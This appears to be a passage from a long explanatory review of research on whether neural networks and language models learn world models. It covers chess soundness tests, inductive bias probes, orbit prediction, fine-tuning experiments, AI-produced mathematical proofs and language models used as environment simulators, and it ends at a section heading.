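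Soundness is a weaker requirement than recovering an automaton. The corridor model that always predicts S, for example, is sound but fails the automaton definition. Balogh and Jelasity focus on soundness because, according to earlier theoretical work, no learner can be guaranteed to recover all and only the valid sequences from examples alone, while soundness is possible under reasonable assumptions. Their method needs no probability cut-off, only a program that distinguishes legal moves from illegal ones, so it also works for rules too complicated for a finite automaton.

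The strongest opponent they tested looks one move ahead. For each of its legal moves, it checks how much probability the model would give to the model's most likely illegal reply, then plays the move that makes this probability highest. The other opponents include one that plays at random and one that plays the legal move to which the model gives the lowest probability, a strategy based on the detours used by Vafa and colleagues.

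One study trained 24 chess models with 86 million parameters each, using six collections of games and four training methods. None of the models was sound, meaning that each could be led to choose an illegal move. One model trained on ten million random games chose a legal move 99.86 percent of the time in ordinary test games. At that rate, it should get through 50 moves without an illegal move about 93 percent of the time. But it made an illegal move in 97.2 percent of games against the strongest opponent and in 67.3 percent against random play.

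But fewer than half of those failures were illegal moves. The model made an illegal move in 44.5 percent of all games against the strongest opponent. In the other games it lost, it predicted that the game was over when it wasn't. This also breaks the rules, but recognising checkmate or stalemate is a different skill from knowing how the pieces move. The headline figure therefore overstates how often the model lost track of legal moves.

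The models trained on human games seemed more reliable at first. Against one trained on 16 million games from the website Lichess, the strongest opponent succeeded in just under 40 percent of games that began with openings from the training data, but in 86 percent of those that began with 60 random legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that such a model favours a small number of good moves and so tends to stay in familiar positions. As with efficient taxi routes, good chess games do not show the model the difference between a bad move and an illegal one.

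The researchers trained some of the models on the full list of legal next moves instead of the single move that was played. These models usually lasted longer before their first mistake, although the strongest opponent still defeated nearly all of them eventually. Many also became unreliable once a game was longer than any in the training data. The legal moves on a board rarely depend on how many moves came before, so this unreliability is evidence against the idea that the models choose moves only from a representation of the position. It may also arise because a transformer receives information about each token's place in the sequence, and these models were not trained on later places.

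Balogh and Jelasity also trained probes to read the board. Many of the probes were accurate, but training a model and its probe together barely improved the model's soundness. An opponent that tried to confuse the probe did worse against the models trained on random games than one that played at random. They conclude that the board representations play little or no causal role in most of the models.

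This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The probes read only the last layer, where the network may have already computed its move and no longer use the board. In the Manhattan network, position edits worked best in layer 11 of 48. The chess researchers did not edit the encoded board and check whether the next move changed as predicted, the test that succeeded for Othello and Manhattan. Their results are good evidence against the probes they used, but an earlier layer could still encode a usable board.

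### A wrong map or a wrong position

Suppose two corridor models both sometimes play R on square 5. One has learned a corridor with six squares. The other has learned the correct corridor but occasionally tracks its position incorrectly and treats square 5 as square 4. The two can make the same number of illegal moves, and neither meets the automaton definition.

The pattern of errors can help distinguish a wrong map from a failure to keep track of position. The model with six squares should make its mistake however the counter reached square 5, while the one that loses count should make it mainly after long or unusual walks. The drawings of Manhattan could not show this difference, because the program had to turn every illegal move into a street. The control did not rule out either explanation, because its errors were single turns changed at random. A better control would be a simulated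 taxi that has the correct map but sometimes mistakes one intersection for another and chooses its next turn accordingly. If its routes produced an equally tangled drawing, the drawing would not be evidence of a wrong map.

A network with no map could also produce the same routes and mistakes by using a large enough collection of partial rules, so output alone cannot show that a network has a map. Beckmann and colleagues could rule this out only by changing the encoded position and observing that the next turn changed to match. They needed the network's parameters and many visits to each intersection to find how the network encoded it.

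Internal evidence also has a weakness, because it can miss differences in performance. Beckmann and colleagues found similarly good maps in the large network and two of the smaller networks trained on random walks, but the two smaller ones stayed on real streets in about 97 percent of the random trips, compared with 91.5 percent for the large one. They lost their position less often, perhaps because they had trained for longer. The output tests, but not the maps, show that either would be a better choice for a user who wants directions.

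How to fix the errors depends on their cause. A network that has the streets wrong needs more examples of those streets, while one that loses track of its position needs training on the situations where that happens. For the Manhattan network, Beckmann and colleagues suggest training on long rides with distant destinations.

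## Tests of how a model learns a new task

A network that has organised its knowledge around the true states of a domain should need only a few examples to learn a new task that depends on those states. Vafa and colleagues built a test on this idea, called an inductive bias probe, to apply their definition based on inductive bias. They fine-tune the model, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of new examples, and then examine only the answers it gives, not its activations as in the probes described earlier.

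### The inductive bias probe

The researchers give every state a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 inputs, each labelled according to its state, and collect the copy's answers for other inputs. They repeat this with 100 random labellings, starting from a fresh copy each time. The test measures whether the copies treat two inputs alike when they lead to the same state and differently when they don't. It doesn't measure accuracy, because a state that was missing from the examples has no single right answer.

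Let φ(x) be the state that input x leads to, and let m_D(x) be the model's answer after fine-tuning on the data set D. The two scores are the inductive bias towards respecting state (R-IB) and towards distinguishing state (D-IB):

R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

The probabilities are averages over data sets and pairs of inputs. In the painted corridor, for example, suppose we fine-tune a copy of the model on each of four different paintings. L and SL both end on square 2, while S and RL both end on square 3. The copies answer as follows:

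| Painting | L | SL | S | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | red | red | red | red |
| Second | red | red | plain | plain |
| Third | plain | red | red | red |
| Fourth | plain | plain | plain | red |

Pairs that end on the same square get the same answer in 6 of 8 comparisons, so R-IB is 0.75. Pairs that end on different squares get the same answer in 8 of 16, so D-IB is 0.5. Two squares painted at random match half the time, so a model that followed the squares perfectly would also have a D-IB of 0.5. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect. On such a scale, this model would have an R-IB of 0.5, halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and a D-IB of 1.

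Neither score means much on its own, because a model that always answers "plain" gets a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero, and a model that answers at random gets the reverse.

### Corridors and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues tested five kinds of network on Othello and on a corridor like ours, except that the counter starts at the left end. They first trained each network to predict the next move, which is called pretraining. As a control, they ran the same test on untrained networks of the same designs. The table gives R-IB first and D-IB second. RNNs and LSTMs are older designs that carry a memory from token to token, and the two Mamba networks are state-space models.

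| Network | Corridor, untrained | Corridor, pretrained | Othello, untrained | Othello, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35, 0.75 | 0.57, 0.80 | 0.23, 0.99 | 0.63, 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46, 0.72 | 0.78, 0.92 | 0.44, 0.68 | 0.56, 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27, 0.74 | 0.48, 0.68 | 0.71, 0.84 | 0.70, 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26, 0.77 | 0.57, 0.87 | 0.30, 0.93 | 0.68, 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24, 0.79 | 0.62, 0.86 | 0.47, 0.90 | 0.65, 0.69 |

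After pretraining, each network's top-ranked move was always legal in the corridor and legal more than 99 percent of the time in Othello. The inductive bias scores were much weaker. In the corridor, pretraining helped every network treat equivalent walks alike, but the transformer scored lowest of the five networks, and scores generally fell as the corridor grew from two squares to five. In Othello, pretraining left the transformer's R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB.

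Yet pretraining helped the transformer learn other things about the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for the untrained transformer. When the task was to predict whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half, the pretrained transformer was right 96.5 percent of the time and the untrained one 85.5 percent.

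Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better inductive bias scores also did better on these tasks. They summarise the scores as a ratio, R-IB / (1 − D-IB), and report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between this ratio and the results, without their signs. The correlation with accuracy on a third task, about discs along the edge, is −0.96 when recalculated from their published figures for all ten networks, which means that networks with higher ratios did worse. This is largely due to the untrained RNN, which answered almost at random on the random labels, giving it a ratio of about 23, and then learned the edge task worst of all. But the correlation is also negative among the five pretrained networks. The ratio is therefore no guide to how well a network will learn a useful new task.

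The study's other main finding, that the networks tend to group together states with the same legal moves, is more secure. Vafa and colleagues tested for this because next-move prediction rewards a network for identifying legal moves. They calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different states with the same legal moves, such as squares 2 and 3, and for pairs with different legal moves. In the corridor, the transformer scored 0.63 on pairs with the same legal moves and 0.71 on pairs with different ones. In Othello, it scored 0.46 and 0.63. All five networks scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to draw the whole Othello board, it often got discs wrong but drew a board with exactly the right legal moves.

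This is only a tendency, since a network that relied entirely on the legal moves would score zero on the first kind of pair. Beckmann and colleagues found similar codes for Manhattan intersections with the same legal turns, which suggests how this tendency could arise in a network that does distinguish its states. A network that learns a label for one code will tend to apply it to similar codes until further examples correct it.

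### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses, which was enough to predict them. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs falling apples and tides:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits well takes the same step.

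The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens from ten million simulated solar systems. They divided each axis of space into 7,000 bins, and the network predicted the bins of each planet's next position. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Planets move little between observations, so a program that repeated the last position would explain about 99.8 percent of the variation within an orbit. The network's squared error was still about 6,000 times smaller than that program's.

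The researchers then fine-tuned the network to output the force on a planet. Given 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest badly. In a larger version, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions for other systems. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. As a control, they gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search then found Newton's law in all five samples.

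Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, and a formula search can return a different formula each time if the predictions follow no simple pattern. The experiment is good evidence that the network had not learned to extrapolate by Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it had learned several other laws.

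The task may also look unfair, because the force on a planet depends on its mass, which no network could work out from positions alone. The mass has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues therefore added two known forces from each test system to the fine-tuning data, so the network only had to predict the effect of distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses and got nearly the same results.

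An appendix describes a smaller test on three large language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers couldn't fine-tune these models, so they put the examples in the prompt. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet around its sun, gave a number for ten of them, and asked for the rest. The researchers did not tell the models that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and the formulas fitted to them were simpler than the small network's but did not describe the physics any better.

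All three models can state Newton's law of gravitation, but they evidently didn't connect it with the numbers they were given. Multiplying each force by the squared distance would have revealed the law, because the product is constant within a single solar system. In the example prompt that Vafa and colleagues published, the product is about 0.0212 for both of the labelled points shown.

Later models can find an unfamiliar law when the task makes clear that there is one. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gave models 22 simulated worlds with strange forces, such as one that periodically reverses, and let them run experiments. To pass, a model had to predict the motion of new particles and explain the law correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26 percent of the worlds in a single attempt and half of them within five attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 predicted positions more accurately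 but passed only 36 percent within five attempts, so even here good prediction did not guarantee a good explanation. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that the model settles on a type of law early and then only adjusts the numbers.

Without such a hint, models do much worse. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 12 models in simulated rooms where one physical law had been altered, and told them only to explore. GPT-6 Astra identified the altered law and supported its answer with experiments in 7 of 42 runs, and the other 11 models never did. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra to look for a law and gave it a clue, it succeeded in 12 of 42 runs. With so few runs, that difference could be due to chance.

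These models write out hypotheses and test them. The inductive bias probe instead measures which assumptions guide a network's predictions when it has only a few examples and cannot test hypotheses.

### Continuous coordinates and a short memory

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit network's failure to the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts training with a random code, so the network initially has no information about which bins are neighbours. In the finished network, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these codes with an R² of only 0.86, and the codes for points on a circle broke up into four fuzzy clouds. A network that can't measure distance accurately can't calculate a force that depends on it. More data helps, but finer bins need more of it. In experiments with simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that

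1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map.

They first gave the network positions as continuous numbers, so it didn't have to learn which positions are close together. With continuous positions, small errors accumulate when the network continues an orbit from its own predictions, so they also added random noise to the past positions during training. With a suitable amount of noise, this network predicted orbits better than any network that used bins. Finally, they varied how many past positions the network could see, from 100 down to two.

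The last change determined what linear probes found inside the network. In the network that saw two positions, a probe could read the force with an R² of about 0.999, compared with roughly 0.9 in the network that saw 100. The network that saw 100 positions instead encoded the shape and orientation of the ellipse, which a probe could read with an R² of about 0.998. Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian network predicted better because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

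This explains much of the failure but doesn't rebut Vafa and colleagues' conclusion. Liu and colleagues' best predictor did not encode the force precisely, so accurate prediction did not lead to Newton's law there either. They also relied on probes and did not repeat the fine-tuning test, so we don't know whether the Newtonian network would use the force when learning a new task.

Finding the force in the Newtonian network is also less surprising than it sounds. When the time step Δt is short, the positions r of a planet satisfy

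r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees two positions and predicts the third has to supply the last term somehow, and a weighted sum of the three positions is enough to recover it. Two positions are enough only because every star in these simulations has the same mass. In the original data the stars' masses varied tenfold, and nobody could tell from two positions how strongly the star was pulling.

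The Keplerian network arguably has a world model too. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, an ellipse and the planet's place and direction of travel on it contain the same information as the planet's position and velocity. Vafa and colleagues gave the orbit network new tasks that were linear functions of Newton's variables. Many of those tasks would be hard for a network that had all the necessary information but organised it in Kepler's way.

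### Whether fine-tuning reaches what a model knows

A model may do poorly after fine-tuning because it lacks the relevant knowledge, or because fine-tuning failed to make use of it. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) gives a clear example of the second. Park trained a small transformer on seven kinds of geometry question about 5,075 real cities, identified only by number. The tasks included finding the distance between two cities and finding an angle. The training data contained no coordinates, but the model's activations formed a recognisable map of the world.

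Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on 100,000 examples of a single kind of question that included them. If this had added the new cities to the network's map, the network should have been able to answer the other kinds of question about them too. Fine-tuning on angles improved its answers to all the other kinds, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use the new cities only in questions about distance.

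Fine-tuning on distance questions together with another kind even gave worse results than fine-tuning on the other kind alone. When the fine-tuning included distance questions, a probe trained on the real cities misplaced the invented ones, with errors almost ten times as large as after fine-tuning without them. A network that had the invented cities in its training data from the start placed them as accurately as any others, so their location did not cause the errors. Fine-tuning can therefore store new facts without adding them to a good map that the network already has. Park's network is small, and large language models may behave differently.

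Something similar may have happened in the Othello test. The activations of an Othello network carry information about the list of moves as well as the board, and a network can fit random labels using either. The board is much more useful for predicting which colour has more discs. This would explain why pretraining helped so much with that question but not with the random labels. A shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation, because when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on 500 examples instead of 100, its R-IB fell from 0.70 to 0.58, although its D-IB rose from 0.62 to 0.85.

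A low inductive bias score could mean that a model has no world model, or that it has one but doesn't use it to learn new tasks. The difference hardly matters to someone who plans to fine-tune the model, because an unused world model won't help them much, but it matters a great deal when judging whether the model has a world model at all. Earlier experiments found a representation of the board inside an Othello network and changed the network's moves by editing it, so a low score is poor evidence that such a network doesn't represent the board.

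### Hidden facts in scattered documents

Language models have also passed a demanding test of this kind. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on roughly 25,000 statements about five cities identified only by number. One statement was that City 50337 is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. A single distance only places the city somewhere on a circle, so one has to combine several to work out that it is Paris. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single statement would reveal the answer.

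When asked which city a number stood for, the model gave the right name 56 percent of the time, without writing out any reasoning. It could also answer questions that depended on knowing the city. When asked to choose the food people commonly eat there, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the alternatives, it gave the right one an average probability of 57 percent. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, so the fine-tuned model seems to have identified the cities during fine-tuning and not when answering.

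The method also worked for facts unrelated to geography. After fine-tuning on inputs and outputs of functions with meaningless names, GPT-3.5 could write correct definitions of most of the simple ones, such as x + 14. It could also work out the input from an output, although the training examples only went from input to output. Treutlein and colleagues think it avoided the reversal curse because it could already invert simple functions. It did poorly on more complicated functions, and when it had to apply one function to the result of another, it was only 6 percentage points better than the baseline.

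GPT-3.5 had already been trained on a lot of text about Paris, so connecting "City 50337" with what it had learned would make thousands of statements easier to predict. The orbit network lacked this advantage because its earlier training hadn't required it to represent forces, and random labels on Othello boards don't correspond to anything a network could have learned before. Fine-tuning seems to draw on existing knowledge when that knowledge provides a short explanation of the new examples.

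Even then, the model did not always use its knowledge. Its distances to faraway cities were off by 283 kilometres on average. Its distances to cities within 2,000 kilometres were worse, although a model that simply treated City 50337 as Paris should have handled those too. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that it struggled with short distances because the fine-tuning data contained none.

Later experiments found that models also draw conclusions about themselves. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes one in which researchers fine-tuned models to choose risky options, and the models then described themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes another, in which a model that had learned to give 19th-century names for birds began to act as if it came from the 19th century in other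 contexts too. That is a reasonable guess about who would write such names, but it goes well beyond the information about birds in the examples.

*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that good and bad inferences from newly learned facts have the same source. In experiments with five language models, fine-tuning led models to associate a fact with its apparent consequences whether or not the two were causally connected. Suppose the fine-tuning examples say that several people live in Paris and speak French, and that several others live in Lyon and like chess. A model that then reads only that Marie has moved to Lyon may conclude that she likes chess as readily as it would conclude that someone in Paris speaks French. A test that covers only true consequences would count the answer about French as a success and miss the error about chess, so researchers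 who want evidence of a world model also need to test for consequences that don't follow.

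## Current models on unfamiliar problems and as simulators

Few outsiders can fine-tune the strongest models or read their activations, so most evidence about these models comes from their output. The output is more informative when the right answer can't have been in the training text. Researchers used to ensure this by altering familiar problems. In autumn 2026, AI systems began to solve famous unsolved problems. Researchers have also asked models to simulate an environment, to compare the models' predictions with what really happens.

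### Familiar problems with something changed

The best-known test using altered problems is GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2025. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and made 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. A model that knows the method should do about as well on the variants as on the originals. But accuracy fell consistently across 25 models, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

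Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant clauses to problems and reported that this lowered accuracy by up to 65 percent. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five small ones from the total.

Other tests changed the rules of familiar tasks. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 problems such as addition in base 9, where 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89. GPT-4 was almost always right in base 10 but much less reliable in base 9, even though the method is the same.

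The result for changed numbers now looks weaker. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the original 25 models. A model that doesn't know how to solve a problem will fail most of its 50 variants, so 5,000 answers contain much less information than answers to 5,000 separate problems. When they allowed for this, only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for number size removed the effect in four of the eight. When one small model, phi-2, wrote a program to do the arithmetic, it no longer did worse on the variants, so it had probably chosen the right method and then miscalculated. For two others, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned from the training data.

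A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real. If a model solves 80 of the 100 original problems, the standard error of its score is about four percentage points, so a small decline could go undetected. Długosz and colleagues also left out the irrelevant clauses and tested only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Their work undermines a general claim about language models but provides little evidence about the strongest ones.

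*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on bigger changes, using 220 questions such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. Another model, GPT-5.4, graded the explanations on whether they clearly stated and supported their causal links, and whether they covered the mechanisms and constraints listed for each question. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. All six models did worse on history and society than on science and technology. One error was "premise drift", in which an answer goes back to assuming the world as it is.

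These scores are hard to interpret. The score for causal links doesn't test whether a link is true, so an answer can gain points by spelling out a false step. It can also lose points by leaving out an obvious one. The judge and the top-scoring model come from the same company. The questions came from public sites such as Quora and *xkcd What If*, so the models may have read discussions of similar questions.

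The altered-physics experiments in the previous section give clearer evidence because each simulated world has a known law. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, often failed them, so current models still have trouble with some changed rules, at least when they must discover the rules themselves.

### Open problems solved in autumn 2026

Unsolved problems offer better protection against memorisation, since no text contains their solutions. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

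The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help and many of its citations irrelevant. But she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing a possible solution with so much redundancy that a checker can test it by reading only a few symbols. Moshkovitz noted that the new code was neither the "long code" nor the "short code", which were already known in the field.

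On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), they are

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

In an n-by-n grid, both formulas have n! terms. There is a well-known shortcut for the determinant, but nobody had found one for the permanent. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's model proved that computing the permanent with additions and multiplications takes at least

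2^(c (log n)^(4/3))

operations for large n, where c is a positive constant. This eventually exceeds every polynomial nᵏ, because nᵏ = 2^(k log n) and (log n)^(4/3) grows faster than k log n.

Many parts of the argument were already known. Fortnow notes that it adapts an existing theory by Volker Strassen and divides the problem into two cases. One case ends with diagonalization, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book" in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). He describes the step before it, a kind of compression, as highly nontrivial. Neither company's proof uses geometric complexity theory, a research programme long aimed at this question.

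Bill Gasarch, Fortnow's co-blogger at Computational Complexity, accepts that AI is combining known ideas but doubts that current language models can come up with new ones (*AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, 2026). VP ≠ VNP fits this description reasonably well, but Moshkovitz's new code fits it less easily. The disagreement may be partly about words, since nobody has a precise test for when a combination of known ideas counts as a new one.

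Some results also contradicted what experts expected. The time needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n^ω, and many researchers were extremely confident that ω was 2. In late November, OpenAI's models proved that ω is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, found this even more surprising because he had expected any proof that ω exceeds 2 to be extremely hard. A system that repeated the prevailing view in its training text would have answered 2.

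### What a new proof shows about a model

When an Anthropic model proved the Riemann hypothesis, Aaronson titled his post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). The title is a joke about the claim that language models only stitch together forms that tend to occur together. A sceptic could reply that a model that only did this might still find a proof if it made enough attempts and a computer rejected the failures. Many of the proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

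Such a checker could greatly help even a system that only imitates the look of proofs. Suppose the system gets each step of a 1,000-step proof right one time in ten. Its chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one attempt is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If Lean rejects each wrong step immediately, the system needs about ten attempts per step, or about 10,000 in total.

But Lean tests only whether a step is valid, and many valid steps lead nowhere. If each point has ten valid steps and only one leads to the theorem, choosing among them at random again has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of success. To find the proof, a system needs some way to recognise promising steps. For a theorem that nobody has proved, the wording of earlier proofs is unlikely to be enough to identify them. The new proofs are therefore strong evidence that these models have learned something about mathematical structure beyond surface patterns.

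The models may still have learned a large collection of partial rules about which technique suits which problem. In Othello-GPT, such rules worked together with a representation of the board, but nobody can tell from a finished proof whether the same is true of these models. The proofs show what the models can do, but not how reliably, because we don't know how many attempts failed.

Success in mathematics doesn't show whether a model can track everyday situations, because formal proofs make tracking unusually easy. The problem statement contains everything relevant, and after each step the proof assistant Lean can display what the model may assume and what it still has to prove, so the model can read the current state instead of inferring it. By contrast, if a user writes that Ana left her umbrella at the office and walked home in a storm, the model should infer that she is wet and that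 the umbrella is still at the office, although the user stated neither. If Ana's flatmate then offers to lend her one, the model also has to work out what the flatmate knows.

Training differs too, because developers can use a proof checker to grade millions of attempted proofs automatically. They have no comparable way to check whether a remark will offend a colleague or whether a shelf will hold a row of books. Improving at mathematics may well make a model better at such questions, but researchers have to measure that separately.

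### Predicting what an environment will do

Text environments are somewhat closer to everyday situations. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested language models as simulators. As in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, each model had to predict how an environment would respond to an agent's latest action. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real response exactly and correctly indicated whether the task was complete.

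The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and for a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on records of each environment.

| Environment | Claude, no examples | Claude, three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.73 | 77.04 | 99.87 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 56.83 | 73.08 | 98.60 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.70 | 49.12 | 70.60 |
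| WebShop (online shopping) | 58.80 | 56.65 | 79.05 |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 48.90 |

A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters did about as well as Qwen2.5. Claude improved when given three examples, and Li and colleagues conclude from this that current models already have some knowledge of how such environments work and adapt it quickly.

Claude may also have learned each environment's phrasing from the examples. Without examples, GPT-5 predicted 13 percent of SciWorld's responses exactly, while the much weaker GPT-4o-mini predicted 41 percent. Yet when the models acted as agents in SciWorld, GPT-5 completed 68 percent of the tasks and GPT-4o-mini completed 13 percent. Exact matching can therefore badly underestimate a model's grasp of a domain, as it evidently did for GPT-5.

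The simulator achieved its near-perfect scores in ALFWorld and SciWorld after receiving a full description of the starting state, which could include things hidden from the agent, such as the contents of a closed drawer. It had to track changes but didn't have to infer what was hidden. Memorised floor plans don't explain the ALFWorld score, because when Li and colleagues used new layouts and new types of room, agents still succeeded about as often in the simulation as in the real environment.

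### Plans made in a simulation

A simulator that predicts single steps well can still be unreliable over a long task, because each prediction becomes part of the input for the next. With 79 percent accuracy per step, as in WebShop, it has only a 9 percent chance of predicting ten steps in a row correctly, assuming its errors are independent. With SciWorld's 98.6 percent, the chance is 87 percent.

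To measure the effect on a whole task, Li and colleagues let an agent work inside the simulation, recorded its actions, and replayed them in the real environment. The consistency ratio is

CR = success rate of the replayed actions / success rate when the agent works in the real environment

GPT-5 completed 51 percent of WebShop tasks in the real shop. The actions it chose in the simulated shop completed 31 percent, a ratio of 0.61. The average ratio across seven agents was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop. The WebShop average is far higher than expected from a 9 percent chance of simulating ten steps perfectly, because many errors concern products that the agent doesn't want.

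WebShop is difficult mainly because the simulator has to invent the results of each search. When Li and colleagues started the simulation with real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to almost 1. The simulator is therefore much better at predicting what follows from a page than at guessing which products the shop sells, which nobody could know without seeing the catalogue.

The choice of training data mattered, as it did for the Manhattan taxi routes. The simulators had learned from GPT-4o's actions and were less reliable for weaker agents, which do things GPT-4o rarely does. In one SciWorld experiment, Li and colleagues replaced 4,000 records of GPT-4o's behaviour with 1,000 from each of four agents. The ratio for GPT-4o-mini, which was not one of the four, rose from 0.49 to 0.81.

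### Whether the agent would do the same thing

The consistency ratio can be high even if the simulation and the real environment disagree about individual tasks. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, therefore calculate a pairwise ratio, which is the share of the tasks an agent completes in the real environment that its replayed actions also complete. In WebShop, a small agent, Qwen3-8B, completed 29 of 200 tasks in the real shop and its replayed actions completed 24, which gives a consistency ratio of 0.83. Only ten tasks were completed both times, so the pairwise ratio was 0.34.

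Huang and colleagues also show why text similarity is a poor way to judge a simulator. They altered shop pages by deleting either the product the agent needed or products it didn't need. Pages without the needed product scored 0.96 on a measure of word overlap and the others scored 0.80, although only the pages without the needed product would make the agent fail. GPT-4o made the same mistake when it judged the pages.

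They propose that a simulator should lead an agent to make the same decisions as the real environment would. If h is the history, s the real state and ŝ the predicted one, the agent's probabilities for its next action should satisfy

π(· | h, ŝ) = π(· | h, s)

Most agents don't reveal all these probabilities, so Huang and colleagues use a substitute. They take the action a that an agent really took next and ask a separate model, the reference agent, how probable it finds that action after each version of the state. The simulator's reward is

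R = −| ℓ(a | h, ŝ) − ℓ(a | h, s) |

where ℓ is the average log probability per token. Suppose the action is a single token, and the reference agent gives it a probability of 0.8 after the real page. If the predicted page leaves out the product and the probability falls to 0.05, the reward is −2.77. The simulator also loses reward if it makes the right action too obvious.

Simulators that are too easy can greatly overstate an agent's ability. The smallest agent, Qwen3-0.6B, failed all 200 TextWorld tasks in the real environment but appeared to complete 85 of them in the ordinary simulation. After training with the new reward, the simulator produced only 19 false successes, lowering the rate from 42.5 to 9.5 percent.

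The other gains were uneven. Across 16 combinations of agent, environment and simulator, the pairwise ratio rose in 13 and stayed the same in three. In WebShop it rose from 0.345 to 0.483 for Qwen3-8B but only from 0.730 to 0.740 for GPT-5. Qwen3-8B was also the reference agent. When Huang and colleagues used two other models as the reference, Qwen3-8B's ratio was 0.345 with one and 0.379 with the other. The improvement therefore seems to depend partly on matching the simulator to the agent.

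This standard is weaker than the usual simulator definition, because it allows a simulator to be wrong about anything that doesn't affect the agent's choices. For example, an agent that always buys the first product would make the same decisions even if the simulator made up every other product. A simulator with a high score therefore preserves what one kind of agent needs, but it might not work for an agent with different aims.

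### The sceptics' case

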